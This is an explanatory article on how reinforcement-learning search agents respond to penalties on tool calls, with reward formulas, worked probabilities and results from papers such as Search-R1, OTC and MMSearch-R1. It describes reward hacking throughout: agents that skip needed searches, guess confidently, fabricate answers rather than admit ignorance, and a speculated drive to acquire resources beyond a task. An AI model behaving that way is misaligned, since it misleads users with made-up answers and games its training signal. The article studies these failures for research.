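# Tool-call penalties and confident guessing in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

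## What is a search agent, and why do developers charge it for tool calls?

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, read the results, and search again before it answers. An ordinary language model answers from what it learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from books and websites. That knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, and a model will often fill a gap with something that only sounds right. Developers usually address this by letting the model search. Each request a model makes to an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, is a tool call. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models with a small penalty on tool calls, for reasons that stem from how the agents learned to search.

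### The loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that later work treats as standard. The prompt tells the model to reason in writing every time it gets new information and, if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, to write a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, software pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text. The model can then write another query or end the attempt by writing a final answer. If it does neither, the software inserts a fixed sentence telling it to rethink. The attempt ends after four actions even if the model hasn't answered. The search engine in these experiments covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web.

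A search agent works in a loop, rather than doing one lookup at the start, because when a question chains several facts together, the second query often needs a name that only the first passage supplies (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*).

In an example from Jin and colleagues, a question asks in what city and state the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. A model without search assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on McComb itself, before giving the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret that last search as a verification call, meaning a call that checks an answer the agent already has. One could just as easily call it waste, since the second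 search had already found both the city and the state. A flat penalty per call applies to the third search under either interpretation.

### Training on the outcome alone

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Search-R1 uses an outcome-only reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The quality of the queries and the number of calls don't affect the reward.

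Developers commonly use two algorithms to update the model from these scores. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will score, then moves the model in small steps towards attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the second network. It compares several attempts at the same question, five in Search-R1, and judges each one relative to the group.

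In GRPO the quantity that drives learning is the advantage of each attempt, which Jayadas and colleagues write as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the reward of attempt i. Suppose all five attempts at a question are right, one of them with no search and another after three. All five score 1, none differs from the mean, and the update has no preference between the thrifty attempt and the extravagant one. Now suppose the group is mixed, and the attempts that searched were right more often. Training then favours searching. So an outcome-only reward pushes towards search wherever search helps, and pushes back only where the retrieved text leads the agent into a wrong answer.

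The recipe improves accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, their best 7-billion-parameter model exactly matched the reference answer 43.1% of the time, compared with 30.4% for retrieving passages once at the start and 27.6% for reinforcement learning without search. The number of searches per attempt also rose during training.

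### Words for the decision to search

*Answering from memory* means answering from what the model learned in pretraining, without calling a tool. For example, a model can write "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Papers usually call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge" because it is held in the model's parameters.

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a search as *over-search* if the model could have reached that step's answer from its own knowledge combined with what earlier steps had found. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates two forms of over-search. An unnecessary search is for a question that needed no search, such as the capital of France. A redundant search comes after the agent already has enough evidence to answer.

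*Under-search* is the opposite fault, as when an agent gives last night's football score without looking it up and gets it wrong. Wu and colleagues count any step without a search as under-search if its content turns out wrong. That rule is simple to apply, but it misses lucky guesses and includes reasoning errors that no search would have fixed. The judge prompt in *MetaRAG* (2026) applies the term only to agents that answered too early, on evidence that was insufficient or that they misused. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) tests whether the agent went ahead from an unreliable state, whether or not its conclusion was correct. Because the definitions differ, rates of under-search are hard to compare across papers.

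The *search boundary* is the line between the questions a model can answer from memory and those it must look up. It differs between models and shifts during training. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Any list a developer makes before training of the questions that need a search will therefore be partly wrong by the end of training.

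*Abstention* means saying that the answer is not known or that the evidence is insufficient. For example, the right reply to "Who will be president of the United States in 2075?" is that nobody knows. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which doesn't specify the country or the state).

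For a search agent, abstention also includes saying that its searches didn't find the answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats "not enough information" as one of an agent's possible final outputs. An outcome-only reward gives that output 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the agent's reward but can't lower it. *BAPO* (2026) reports that search agents trained this way "almost never admit" that they don't know.

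### What outcome-only training does to the number of searches

Tang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch, rewarding only outcomes. It learned to search by default, and the share of attempts with no search fell quickly to near zero by step 50. The share of redundant searches, made after the agent already had sufficient evidence, rose throughout training and ended near 50%.

The finished agents behaved in much the same way. Tang and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and an outcome-only reward, then tested them on seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, all three agents searched on every question they could answer correctly from memory. They averaged 2.2 to 2.9 searches per question, with a limit of five.

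The share of these searches that counts as waste depends on how waste is measured. Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model's own answer to each query agreed with what the search returned, and by that test only 13 to 16% of the finished agents' searches were redundant. This is consistent with the 50% figure, which measures whether the model had enough evidence to stop, rather than whether it already knew what it looked up. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on two earlier agents. They cut each transcript just before a search, told the model to answer from its own knowledge, and had a second model compare that answer with the one it gave after searching. The two answers agreed for 27.7% of the search steps of Search-R1 and 20.2% of those of R1-Searcher, another agent from outcome-based training. Because the check tests agreement rather than correctness, it also counts a step as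 over-search when the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

How often an agent searches also depends a good deal on how it was trained. On MuSiQue, a benchmark that gives the number of reasoning steps each question requires, Search-R1 made more searches than there were steps on 51.2% of questions, while R1-Searcher did so on only 10.6%. When Tang and colleagues tested agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 1.25 searches per question, compared with 2.94 for their own outcome-only agent. Search-R1 still searched on 82.8% of the questions that the model could answer from memory. The outcome-only agent was more accurate, at 50.2% against 42.9%. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be explained by the extra searches, but it would be a mistake to assume that those searches were all useless.

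### What a needless call costs

The plainest cost is money. Xie and colleagues put a figure on it with a cost formula for each question:

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches.

Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and the weights follow typical commercial prices. One search costs as much as 500 tokens of the model's own writing, not counting the passages it returns, which the model must also read. The cost per correct response is the total cost divided by the number of correct responses, where abstaining counts as correct on an unanswerable question. Across nine models, the average cost per correct response roughly doubled when search was available, from 382 to 765. Part of the increase was worthwhile, since accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But when Xie and colleagues raised the limit on searches for o4-mini,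 a reasoning model from OpenAI, from 0 to 19, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising.

Tool calls also cause delay, because the model stops writing at every call and waits for the results. During training, so many attempts run at once that the search engine can become the bottleneck. Jayadas and colleagues replaced the exact search index that earlier recipes use with a compressed, approximate one because the exact index timed out under the load.

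Retrieved text can also do harm. Search-R1 did worse with five passages per search than with three, averaging 0.400 against 0.431, and Jin and colleagues suspect that the additional passages were mostly noise. This is weaker evidence against frequent searching than it may seem, because the comparison varied the number of passages per search rather than the number of searches, and a single passage did worse still, at 0.375. Xie and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing models with and without search on unanswerable questions. The share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% without search to 47.7% with it, and the drop was largest when the question left out necessary context. They attribute the drop to models looking for evidence to support some answer when the question had none.

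Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, give another reason to penalize tool calls, unrelated to cost. An agent that hands every problem to a tool gets little practice at solving problems itself, an effect they call cognitive offloading. They assume that each question has a smallest number of calls, possibly zero, with which a given model can answer it correctly, and they argue that the reward should be highest for an attempt that uses exactly that many.

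Developers therefore use a call penalty, which is any reduction of the training reward that depends on whether, or how often, the agent called tools. It can be a fixed deduction per call or something more complex. Any such penalty risks reward hacking, where a model raises its training reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. An agent can avoid a penalty on searches by recognising what it already knows, but also by guessing.

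### The wider worry

Most of this work treats over-search as an efficiency problem, but over-search also bears on a more general concern about AI agents. If more information sometimes raises the reward and almost never lowers it, training on outcomes may teach an agent to acquire more than it needs. That habit might extend beyond Wikipedia passages and become an acquisitive drive, a general tendency to gather information, access or resources beyond what the task requires. A penalty on tool calls looks like a natural remedy, because acquiring things would then lower the agent's reward.

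## How does a charge on tool calls change what pays?

A call penalty makes some searches reduce the agent's expected reward, and the formula determines which ones. The common formulas all start from the outcome-only reward and reduce it for tool calls. They differ in how much each additional call reduces the reward and in whether they also penalize calls when the answer is wrong.

### The main forms

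The simplest form is a fixed cost per call:

reward = correct − λ × m

Here *correct* is 1 or 0, m is the number of tool calls, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per call. With λ = 0.1, an answer after three calls earns 0.7 if it is right and −0.3 if it is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward includes a separate penalty term based on the number of calls or turns. Some developers penalize use only beyond an allowance. *RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans chemical syntheses by working back from a target molecule, has a penalty for using up its budget that is zero up to a threshold of 20, then rises by 0.02 per unit to a maximum of 0.3. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) scales the allowance to the task, so a task requiring four calls permits six before the penalty starts.

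A second form multiplies the reward by a flat factor if the agent made any call at all. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with an image search and a text search as its tools. Their reward is

reward = 0.9 × accuracy × search factor + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score is 1 if the model wrote its output in the required layout. They set the search penalty to 0.1, but their description leaves open whether a right answer that used search keeps 10% or 90% of its accuracy score. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, write the factor as 1 minus the penalty, which gives 0.9. The training results fit that interpretation. Wu, Deng and colleagues report that the agent's reward with the penalty was only slightly lower than without it, which could hardly be true if every answer that used search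 had lost nine tenths of its value. The factor is the same for one search or two, so after the first search the next is free.

Wang and colleagues use a multiplier that keeps falling as calls add up. Their method, OTC (short for optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization), multiplies the reward for correctness by

cos(mπ / (2m + c)),

where c controls how quickly the coefficient falls. They set c to the maximum number of calls, which is 4 for search and 3 for running code. With no calls the angle is 0 and the coefficient is 1. As m grows, the angle approaches π/2 and the coefficient approaches 0. For c = 4, one call gives cos(π/6) = 0.87 and two calls give cos(π/4) = 0.71. An agent that uses its whole allowance always keeps exactly half, because m = c makes the angle π/3.

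The cosine takes no account of what a question requires. A question that takes two lookups loses 29% of its reward even if the agent does everything right. OTC therefore has a variant for GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same question and so allows a comparison. The variant records n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far, and uses that as an estimate of what the question needs. If n is 0, the cosine still applies. Otherwise the coefficient simplifies to

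sin(mπ / (m + n)),

which is 1 when m equals n and falls as m rises above it. *LightSearcher* (2025) has a similar rule with an exponential, e^(−λ × (m − n)), for attempts that use more calls than the minimum. Designers still use OTC's approach: *ToolSciVer* (2026) adopts a coefficient of this type for an agent that checks scientific claims with visual tools. All these versions depend on the estimate n, which a lucky guess can drag down to zero, a problem that a later section takes up.

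The table shows the reward for a correct answer under each form of the penalty, ignoring any format score and using 0.1 as an example value for the fixed penalty.

| Calls made | Fixed cost, λ = 0.1 | Flat multiplier, 0.9 | OTC cosine, c = 4 | OTC variant, n = 1 | OTC variant, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
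| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The dashes mark cases that can't arise, because a correct attempt with fewer calls than n becomes the new n.

### When a search still pays

Let p0 be the agent's chance of being right from memory, and p1 its chance of being right after one search. Without a penalty, searching pays whenever p1 is greater than p0. With a fixed cost, answering from memory earns p0 on average and searching earns p1 − λ, so searching pays only when

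p1 − p0 > λ.

With the flat multiplier, searching earns 0.9 × p1, so it pays only when

0.9 × p1 > p0.

The format score in MMSearch-R1 doesn't change this, since the agent can earn it either way. For OTC's cosine, the figure is 0.87 instead of 0.9. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) independently derives the fixed-cost rule from the theory of rational choice, concluding that a model should use a tool only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the call.

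Suppose an agent would answer a question correctly with probability p0 = 0.50 by guessing and p1 = 0.55 after searching. Under the flat 0.9 multiplier, its expected reward is 0.50 for guessing and 0.495 for searching, so maximizing reward means guessing and giving up five percentage points of accuracy. If instead p0 = 0.05 and p1 = 0.45, the expected reward is 0.05 for guessing and 0.405 for searching, so the agent should still search. A penalty of this size should therefore discourage only searches that help a little.

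On hard questions, a fixed penalty can make guessing the better choice even when searching would help a lot. Suppose the agent is right with probability p0 = 0.02 if it guesses and p1 = 0.10 if it searches. Searching makes it five times as likely to be right, but the gain of 0.08 is smaller than a penalty of λ = 0.1, so the agent does better by guessing, and its guess will be wrong 98% of the time. Under the flat multiplier, the expected reward is 0.09 for searching and 0.02 for guessing, so the agent does better by searching. The multiplier takes a share of the expected reward, so it takes very little when that reward is small. The fixed penalty is the same on every question, so it is largest relative to the expected reward on hard questions, where guesses are least reliable.

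The forms also differ on verification calls. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time after one search, and a second search to check the answer would raise this to 90%. Under the flat multiplier, the second search adds no penalty, so checking raises the reward from 0.72 to 0.81. Under OTC's cosine, checking lowers it from 0.69 to 0.64. In general, a second search raises the reward under the cosine only if it makes the agent at least 22% more likely to be right (0.87/0.71 = 1.22), which checks seldom do when the agent is already usually right.

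The results for MMSearch-R1 roughly follow the break-even rule. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered 38.4% of questions correctly from memory on SimpleVQA, a benchmark of factual questions about images, and 12.8% on MMSearch, which covers recent news and rare knowledge. Two compulsory searches raised its accuracy to about 52% on both. After training with the penalty, the agent made 42.5% of the searches allowed on SimpleVQA and 88.5% on MMSearch, so it searched less where its memory was better. Wu, Deng and colleagues had balanced the training data by including about 1,600 questions answerable without search in a set of 5,000. When they removed either this balancing or the penalty, the search ratio rose to nearly 100%, as the rule predicts. If p0 is close to zero on almost every training question, a 10% discount never makes it worthwhile to skip the search.

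Yan and colleagues object that this penalty is contradictory, because an agent that must search to answer correctly loses reward for searching. It does lose reward, but that doesn't show that it will learn the wrong behavior. When p0 is near zero, 0.9 × p1 is still greater than p0, so searching still gets the most reward. The penalty reverses the ranking only where memory is already nearly as good as search.

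### How much accuracy the price can cost

The flat multiplier has a useful property, which is that it limits the damage. Call an agent perfectly trained if it has found the behaviour with the highest average reward available to it, and let A be the best accuracy the same agent could have reached without the penalty. The argument takes three steps:

1. The behaviour that reaches accuracy A would earn at least 0.9 × A under the penalty, because every right answer earns at least 0.9.
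2. The perfectly trained agent earns at least that much, since otherwise it would do better by switching to that behaviour.
3. Its reward can't exceed its accuracy, because a right answer earns at most 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

So its accuracy is at least 0.9 × A. An agent that could have been right 50% of the time will be right at least 45% of the time. The loss will usually be smaller, since accuracy falls that far only if almost every question is at the break-even point. If half the questions are like the first example above (0.50 and 0.55) and half are like the second (0.05 and 0.45), the best possible accuracy is 50% and the perfectly trained agent gets 47.5%.

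The other forms give weaker guarantees. The same steps applied to OTC's cosine with a limit of four calls give a floor of only 50% of A, because a right answer after four calls keeps half its reward. A fixed penalty of λ per call doesn't guarantee any set proportion of A, only A minus λ times the average number of calls that the most accurate behaviour makes. The outcome-only agent that Tang and colleagues trained averaged 2.94 searches and was right on 50.2% of questions, so at λ = 0.1 the guarantee would be only about 21%. A real agent would probably lose far less accuracy, but the formula doesn't rule out this worst case.

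Wang and colleagues also argue that their reward reduces tool calls without compromising accuracy. They rely on a proof from Arora and Zanette (2025), *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, which studied penalties on the length of a model's reasoning. The proof assumes that the model has enough capacity to give the correct solution to every prompt in the training set. If it does, accuracy can reach 100%, a wrong answer always earns less reward than a correct one, and the penalty only selects the correct response with the fewest tool calls. This assumption is very strong for a search agent. Taken literally, it means the model could memorize the answer to every training question, so the correct response with the fewest tool calls would always be to answer from memory. The proof doesn't cover new questions, or an agent choosing between a guess with a 50% chance of being right and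 a search with a 55% chance, which is the kind of choice where the penalty reduces accuracy.

Some agents trained with the 0.9 multiplier may lose much more than a tenth of their accuracy (the next section gives the measurements), and the multiplier alone can't explain a loss that large. One likely cause is that these agents misjudge what they know. In the example with two kinds of question, an agent that can't tell them apart should search on both, which earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.275 for guessing on both. If it overrates its memory and guesses on both anyway, its accuracy falls to 27.5%, little more than half of what searching would give.

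Wu, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that models judge poorly when they need a tool, though they tested released models that they had not trained with a penalty. The task was to describe 500 people and things drawn from real chat logs. Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, never called the search tool and scored 0.70, when calling it every time would have scored 0.83. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, called the tool every time and also scored 0.70, when calling it for the right 57% of items would have scored 0.83. Even GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 against a best possible 0.94. The best possible score is a little unfair to the models, since it picks the better of two outcomes with hindsight, luck included. The comparison between Mistral and always searching avoids this problem, because always searching requires no hindsight.

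The other likely cause is the training itself. GRPO updates the model using each attempt's advantage over its group, not its raw reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts small penalties. Suppose four of five attempts at a question search and answer correctly, earning 0.9 each after a 0.1 penalty, while the fifth answers from memory. If the fifth is right, it earns 1 and its advantage is +2. If it is wrong, it earns 0 and its advantage is −2. The raw gaps of 0.1 and 0.9 become equal in size after the division. So on average the update favours answering from memory when memory is right more than half the time, although the reward favours it only when memory is right more than 90% of the time. The advantages would be the same with a penalty of 0.01.

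The push changes as answers from memory become more common, because the groups then contain both right and wrong ones. For a question with p0 = 0.6 and p1 = 1, groups of five reach a balance when about 35% of the attempts answer from memory, giving an accuracy of about 86%. A perfectly trained agent would search every time and get 100%. These figures are calculated for an idealised case, not measured in a real run, but they show that an agent can end up below the 90% limit even with a sensible penalty.

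### Why OTC multiplies instead of adding

Wang and colleagues tried adding the tool coefficient to the reward for correctness, instead of multiplying the two, and found that the model earned more reward by making fewer calls without being right. With addition, a wrong answer with no calls earns 1 + 0 = 1, which is more than many agents would earn on average by searching. Suppose a question takes four searches, which raise the chance of being right from 0.05 to 0.45 and lower the tool coefficient from 1 to 0.50. With addition, answering from memory earns an average of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 and searching earns 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the agent should guess. With multiplication, answering from memory earns 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 and searching earns 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, so it should search.

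GRPO makes the problem with subtracting a penalty worse. On a very hard question, all five attempts may be wrong. With a fixed penalty per call, four wrong attempts that each searched once get a reward of −0.1, and one that didn't search gets 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the attempt that didn't search has an advantage of +2, the same as a lone correct answer would get, so the model learns to guess. If the penalty multiplies the reward instead, all five attempts get 0 and the update doesn't favor any of them. This is a serious defect in a fixed penalty per call, because the agent most needs to keep searching on the questions that no attempt gets right.

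Multiplying the reward by a tool-use coefficient doesn't help much if wrong answers still earn a reward that the coefficient scales. Wang and colleagues note that their coefficient could also multiply the sum of a correctness reward and a format reward. A wrong answer in the right format would then earn more if it used fewer calls. They consider this reasonable because using fewer resources is better, especially when the answer is wrong, and they note that the gap between right and wrong answers stays large. But when every attempt in a group is wrong, the update depends only on the small differences between the wrong answers. MMSearch-R1 avoids this by leaving the format score outside the multiplication, so every well-formatted wrong answer earns the same 0.1, however many searches it took.

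Other designs get the same protection by applying the penalty only after success. In RetroAgent, a completed synthesis route earns a reward of 1 minus its penalties, while a failed search normally earns −1 however much of the budget it used, so giving up early doesn't improve the reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) applies the same idea to a bonus for searching, which it gives because some questions require several versions of a query. It multiplies the bonus by the accuracy reward so that the agent can't earn it by making calls without reaching an accurate answer.

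Tang and colleagues subtract their search penalty only if the answer matches the reference completely. Because their accuracy reward gives partial credit for word overlap, a perfect answer can earn less than an imperfect one. If the penalty were 0.1 per search, a perfect answer after three needless searches would earn 0.7, while an answer that scored 0.8 for overlap after the same searches would keep the full 0.8. LexiHorizon's gate avoids this sudden drop in reward because its bonus grows with the accuracy reward.

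What Broke & Why keeps the cost term and adds a grounding reward to stop the agent from guessing from memory. This reward compares the words of the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. An agent that never searches has no passages to match, so it gives up the grounding reward when it avoids the cost. Whether searching is worthwhile then depends on the difference between the two terms. The agent also loses the grounding reward when it answers correctly from memory, so this design can bring back some of the needless searches the cost term was meant to remove.

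### A made-up answer and "I don't know" earn the same

Multiplying the tool-call coefficient by the correctness reward stops a wrong answer that used few tool calls from getting a higher reward than a wrong answer that used many. But a fabricated name and an admission of ignorance still get the same reward, because both have a correctness reward of 0, and 0 times any coefficient is 0.

An outcome-only reward already favours guessing over abstaining, and a call penalty adds to this by lowering only the value of searching. Under the flat multiplier, answering from memory is worth p0, searching is worth 0.9 × p1, and admitting ignorance is worth 0. If the penalty leads an agent to skip a search, its best remaining option is to guess, even when p0 is 0.01, because the formula gives no reward for saying that it hasn't looked.

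The effect is clearest on questions where searching doesn't help. If p0 and p1 are both 0.02, an outcome-only reward gives the agent no reason to prefer guessing to searching, and an agent that searches may find evidence that the question has no answer. With the 0.9 multiplier, guessing immediately is strictly better.

MMSearch-R1 shows how a reward can undermine a designer's own instructions. After a text search, the prompt tells the model to stop and report "Unable to answer due to lack of relevant information" if it still lacks the knowledge to answer. The reward checks for an exact match with the reference answer, so this message gets an accuracy score of 0. It may also lose the format score, because the format rules require a final answer between two markers and the message isn't one. A model that follows the instruction therefore gets, at best, the same reward as for a wrong guess.

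Under a fixed penalty per tool call, an agent that searches thoroughly and admits it found nothing scores lower than one that invents an answer without searching, even if that answer is wrong. At λ = 0.1, abstaining after three searches earns −0.3, while an answer invented without searching earns 0 if it is wrong and 1 if it happens to be right. Reversing this order requires a reward that scores abstention differently from a wrong answer, and a later section examines designs that try this.

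## How much accuracy do agents lose when calls are charged for?

Published measurements of how tool-call penalties change accuracy range from a loss of more than twenty percentage points to a gain of nearly ten. Few experiments fully isolate the penalty's effect, which requires training two agents from the same model, with the same data and algorithm, and changing only the reward. Most experiments also report only one run per agent, so a gap of two or three points may be due to chance.

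### The best case for a penalty

Wang and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a penalty can be harmless. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions (NQ), which contains questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They compared OTC with their reproduction of Search-R1, which uses the outcome-only reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, OTC reduced average searches on NQ from 3.28 to 1.04, while accuracy, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, went from 44.9% to 44.6%. On HotpotQA, searches fell from 3.74 to 1.46 and accuracy went from 38.0% to 38.3%.

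The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the agents gained or lost when OTC replaced the outcome-only reward. The last row gives the average number of searches per question before and after.

| Benchmark | 3B, PPO | 3B, GRPO | 7B, PPO | 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −4.8 | +4.0 | −0.3 | +4.5 |
| HotpotQA | −1.9 | +5.3 | +0.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
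| PopQA | −1.6 | +9.6 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | −2.3 | +8.4 | +3.7 | −2.9 |
| MuSiQue | −0.6 | +4.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Bamboogle | 0.0 | +6.3 | +1.6 | +4.7 |
| Searches | 1.7 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 3.7 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 0.9 |

Only the small model trained with PPO lost accuracy on every benchmark. It averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on each one, whether the questions needed one fact or several, so it seems to have learned to search exactly once. This fits the cosine formula, under which a second search raises the expected reward only if it makes the agent at least 22% more likely to be right. The GRPO agents trained on the variant that penalizes only calls beyond the fewest any correct attempt needed, and the small GRPO agent searched more on the benchmarks with multi-step questions.

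Even where average accuracy hardly changed, the agents got different questions right. On NQ, the larger PPO agent correctly answered 6.5% of questions that the outcome-only agent missed, and missed 6.9% that the outcome-only agent got right.

Wang and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the reward. The new prompt includes instructions to search only when necessary and to "make every search call count and gain helpful results." The search results therefore measure the combined effect of the new reward and the new instructions.

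The OTC mathematics experiments avoid this problem because they kept the baseline's prompt. The agents used a code interpreter and were tested on AIME, an American competition whose 2024 and 2025 sets have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Tool calls fell by at least half in all four comparisons, so the reward can reduce calls without a change to the prompt. The OTC agent solved one problem fewer than the baseline in three comparisons and the same number in the fourth. In total, it gave 30 correct answers out of 120 and the baseline gave 33, a difference too small to show whether the penalty reduced accuracy.

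The baselines also make OTC look a little better. The outcome-only PPO agent with 7 billion parameters averaged between 3.3 and 4.3 searches per question, depending on the benchmark, and some of these averages exceed the limit of four that Wang and colleagues say they set. When Tang and colleagues tested a Search-R1 agent of the same size, it averaged 1.25. A 68% reduction is easier to achieve from a baseline that searches about three times as much.

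Wang and colleagues found that training was less stable with GRPO than with PPO and that OTC delayed an early collapse. Some of the gains with GRPO may therefore come from training staying stable for longer. With 7 billion parameters, OTC with GRPO reached 44.4% on NQ, no better than the 44.9% of the outcome-only PPO agent. The small model's gains are harder to explain this way, since OTC with GRPO beat both outcome-only agents on all seven benchmarks.

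Accuracy also varies for reasons unrelated to the penalty. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues multiplied the whole reward by 2 and by 3. This can't change which behaviour earns the most, because every attempt's reward grows by the same factor. Yet accuracy on NQ fell from 44.6% to 35.4% with the factor of 2 and to 38.9% with the factor of 3, while searches rose from 1.04 to more than 1.5. They suggest that a larger scale makes the reward swing more with each call, which makes learning harder. Scaling the reward changed accuracy by more than most of the changes listed in the table.

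### A 10% penalty on questions about images

Yan and colleagues trained several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with identical data and software, and varied only the reward. One version had the reward of MMSearch-R1, including its 0.9 multiplier for any tool use, and another had the same reward without the multiplier. The penalized version was less accurate than the unpenalized one on all five benchmarks. Their discussion mostly compares the penalized version with their own full method, but that comparison doesn't isolate the penalty because the full method adds a further reward for deciding correctly whether to search.

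The table orders the benchmarks by how often the untrained model answered correctly from memory. The first three columns are percentages, and each arrow goes from the agent's result without the penalty to its result with it. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from memory | Questions searched | Accuracy | Right answers lost per 100 skipped searches | Expected if skipped at random |
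|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 30.4 | 99.0 → 63.4 | 58.5 → 54.7 | 11 | 28 |
| InfoSeek | 23.9 | 100 → 83.2 | 52.1 → 49.7 | 14 | 28 |
| FVQA-test | 20.9 | 99.9 → 83.4 | 61.6 → 56.9 | 28 | 41 |
| LiveVQA | 8.3 | 100 → 88.4 | 32.3 → 29.1 | 28 | 24 |
| MMSearch | 7.2 | 100 → 91.2 | 58.5 → 48.2 | 117 | 51 |

On SimpleVQA the penalty worked roughly as intended. The agent stopped searching on more than a third of the questions and lost 3.8 points of accuracy. Skipping searches at random would have lost about 10 points, because each skipped search would have replaced a 58.5% chance of being right with a 30.4% chance. So the agent could tell to some extent which questions it could answer from memory. On LiveVQA, which covers recent news, it lost slightly more than random skipping would predict. The random-skipping estimate uses the untrained model's memory, which may have changed during training,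 but the pattern is plausible because an agent whose memory is rarely right can safely skip few searches.

Four of the five penalized agents score between 90% and 95% of the unpenalized scores, within the 90% lower limit for a perfectly trained agent. The fifth, MMSearch, reaches only 82% of the unpenalized score.

The drop in accuracy on MMSearch is too large for skipped searches alone to explain. The agent searched on 8.8% fewer of the benchmark's 171 questions, or about 15, but lost about 18 right answers. Even if every skipped search would have led to a right answer, about three losses would remain unexplained. If the agent skipped searches at random, which is more realistic, it would have lost only about eight right answers, leaving about ten unexplained.

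Chance could account for much of the rest. If the two scores came from independent samples of 171 questions each, the margin of error on their difference would be about 10 points either way. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller because both agents answered the same questions, though the two training runs add variation of their own. Another version tested by Yan and colleagues, which gave the agent an extra reward for any tool call, needed or not, supports this interpretation. That agent searched on every MMSearch question, as the outcome-only agent did, but scored 11.7 points lower, at 46.8%. Accuracy on this benchmark can evidently shift by more than ten points with no change in how many questions the agent searches on.

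The penalized agent may also have searched less well when it did search. Yan and colleagues recorded only whether an agent used a tool on each question, not how many of its nine allowed calls it made. Whether it made fewer follow-up searches or wrote worse queries can't be determined from their figures. The 0.9 multiplier doesn't penalize calls after the first, so it doesn't directly discourage follow-up searches. But an agent that searches less during training gets less practice, and they found that the untrained model mainly struggled with how to search. It often chose the wrong one of its two search tools, wrote poor queries and failed to use what it found. Repeated training runs would be needed to distinguish any decline in search skill from chance.

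The other four losses are smaller than MMSearch's but were measured on more questions. LiveVQA has 2,384 questions, so its 3.2-point gap is hard to attribute to the choice of questions. However, the five benchmarks are not independent confirmations, because they all test the same pair of trained agents.

### Penalties that make training collapse

Tang and colleagues tested the simplest design, a fixed penalty on search calls. The agent was less accurate than with the outcome-only reward, its searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed around step 250. They call this reward hacking because the agent avoided searches whether or not it needed the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that GRPO can collapse without any penalty, so a single collapsed run is weak evidence against the penalty, but the sharp drop in searches makes the penalty the more likely cause.

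*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) has a proof that helps explain how such a collapse could happen. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) studies agents that watch video and can zoom in, recall earlier footage or wait for more. Under a fixed penalty, every tool earns less on average than answering directly if

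best accuracy with a tool − accuracy without one < λ × C / (1 + η),

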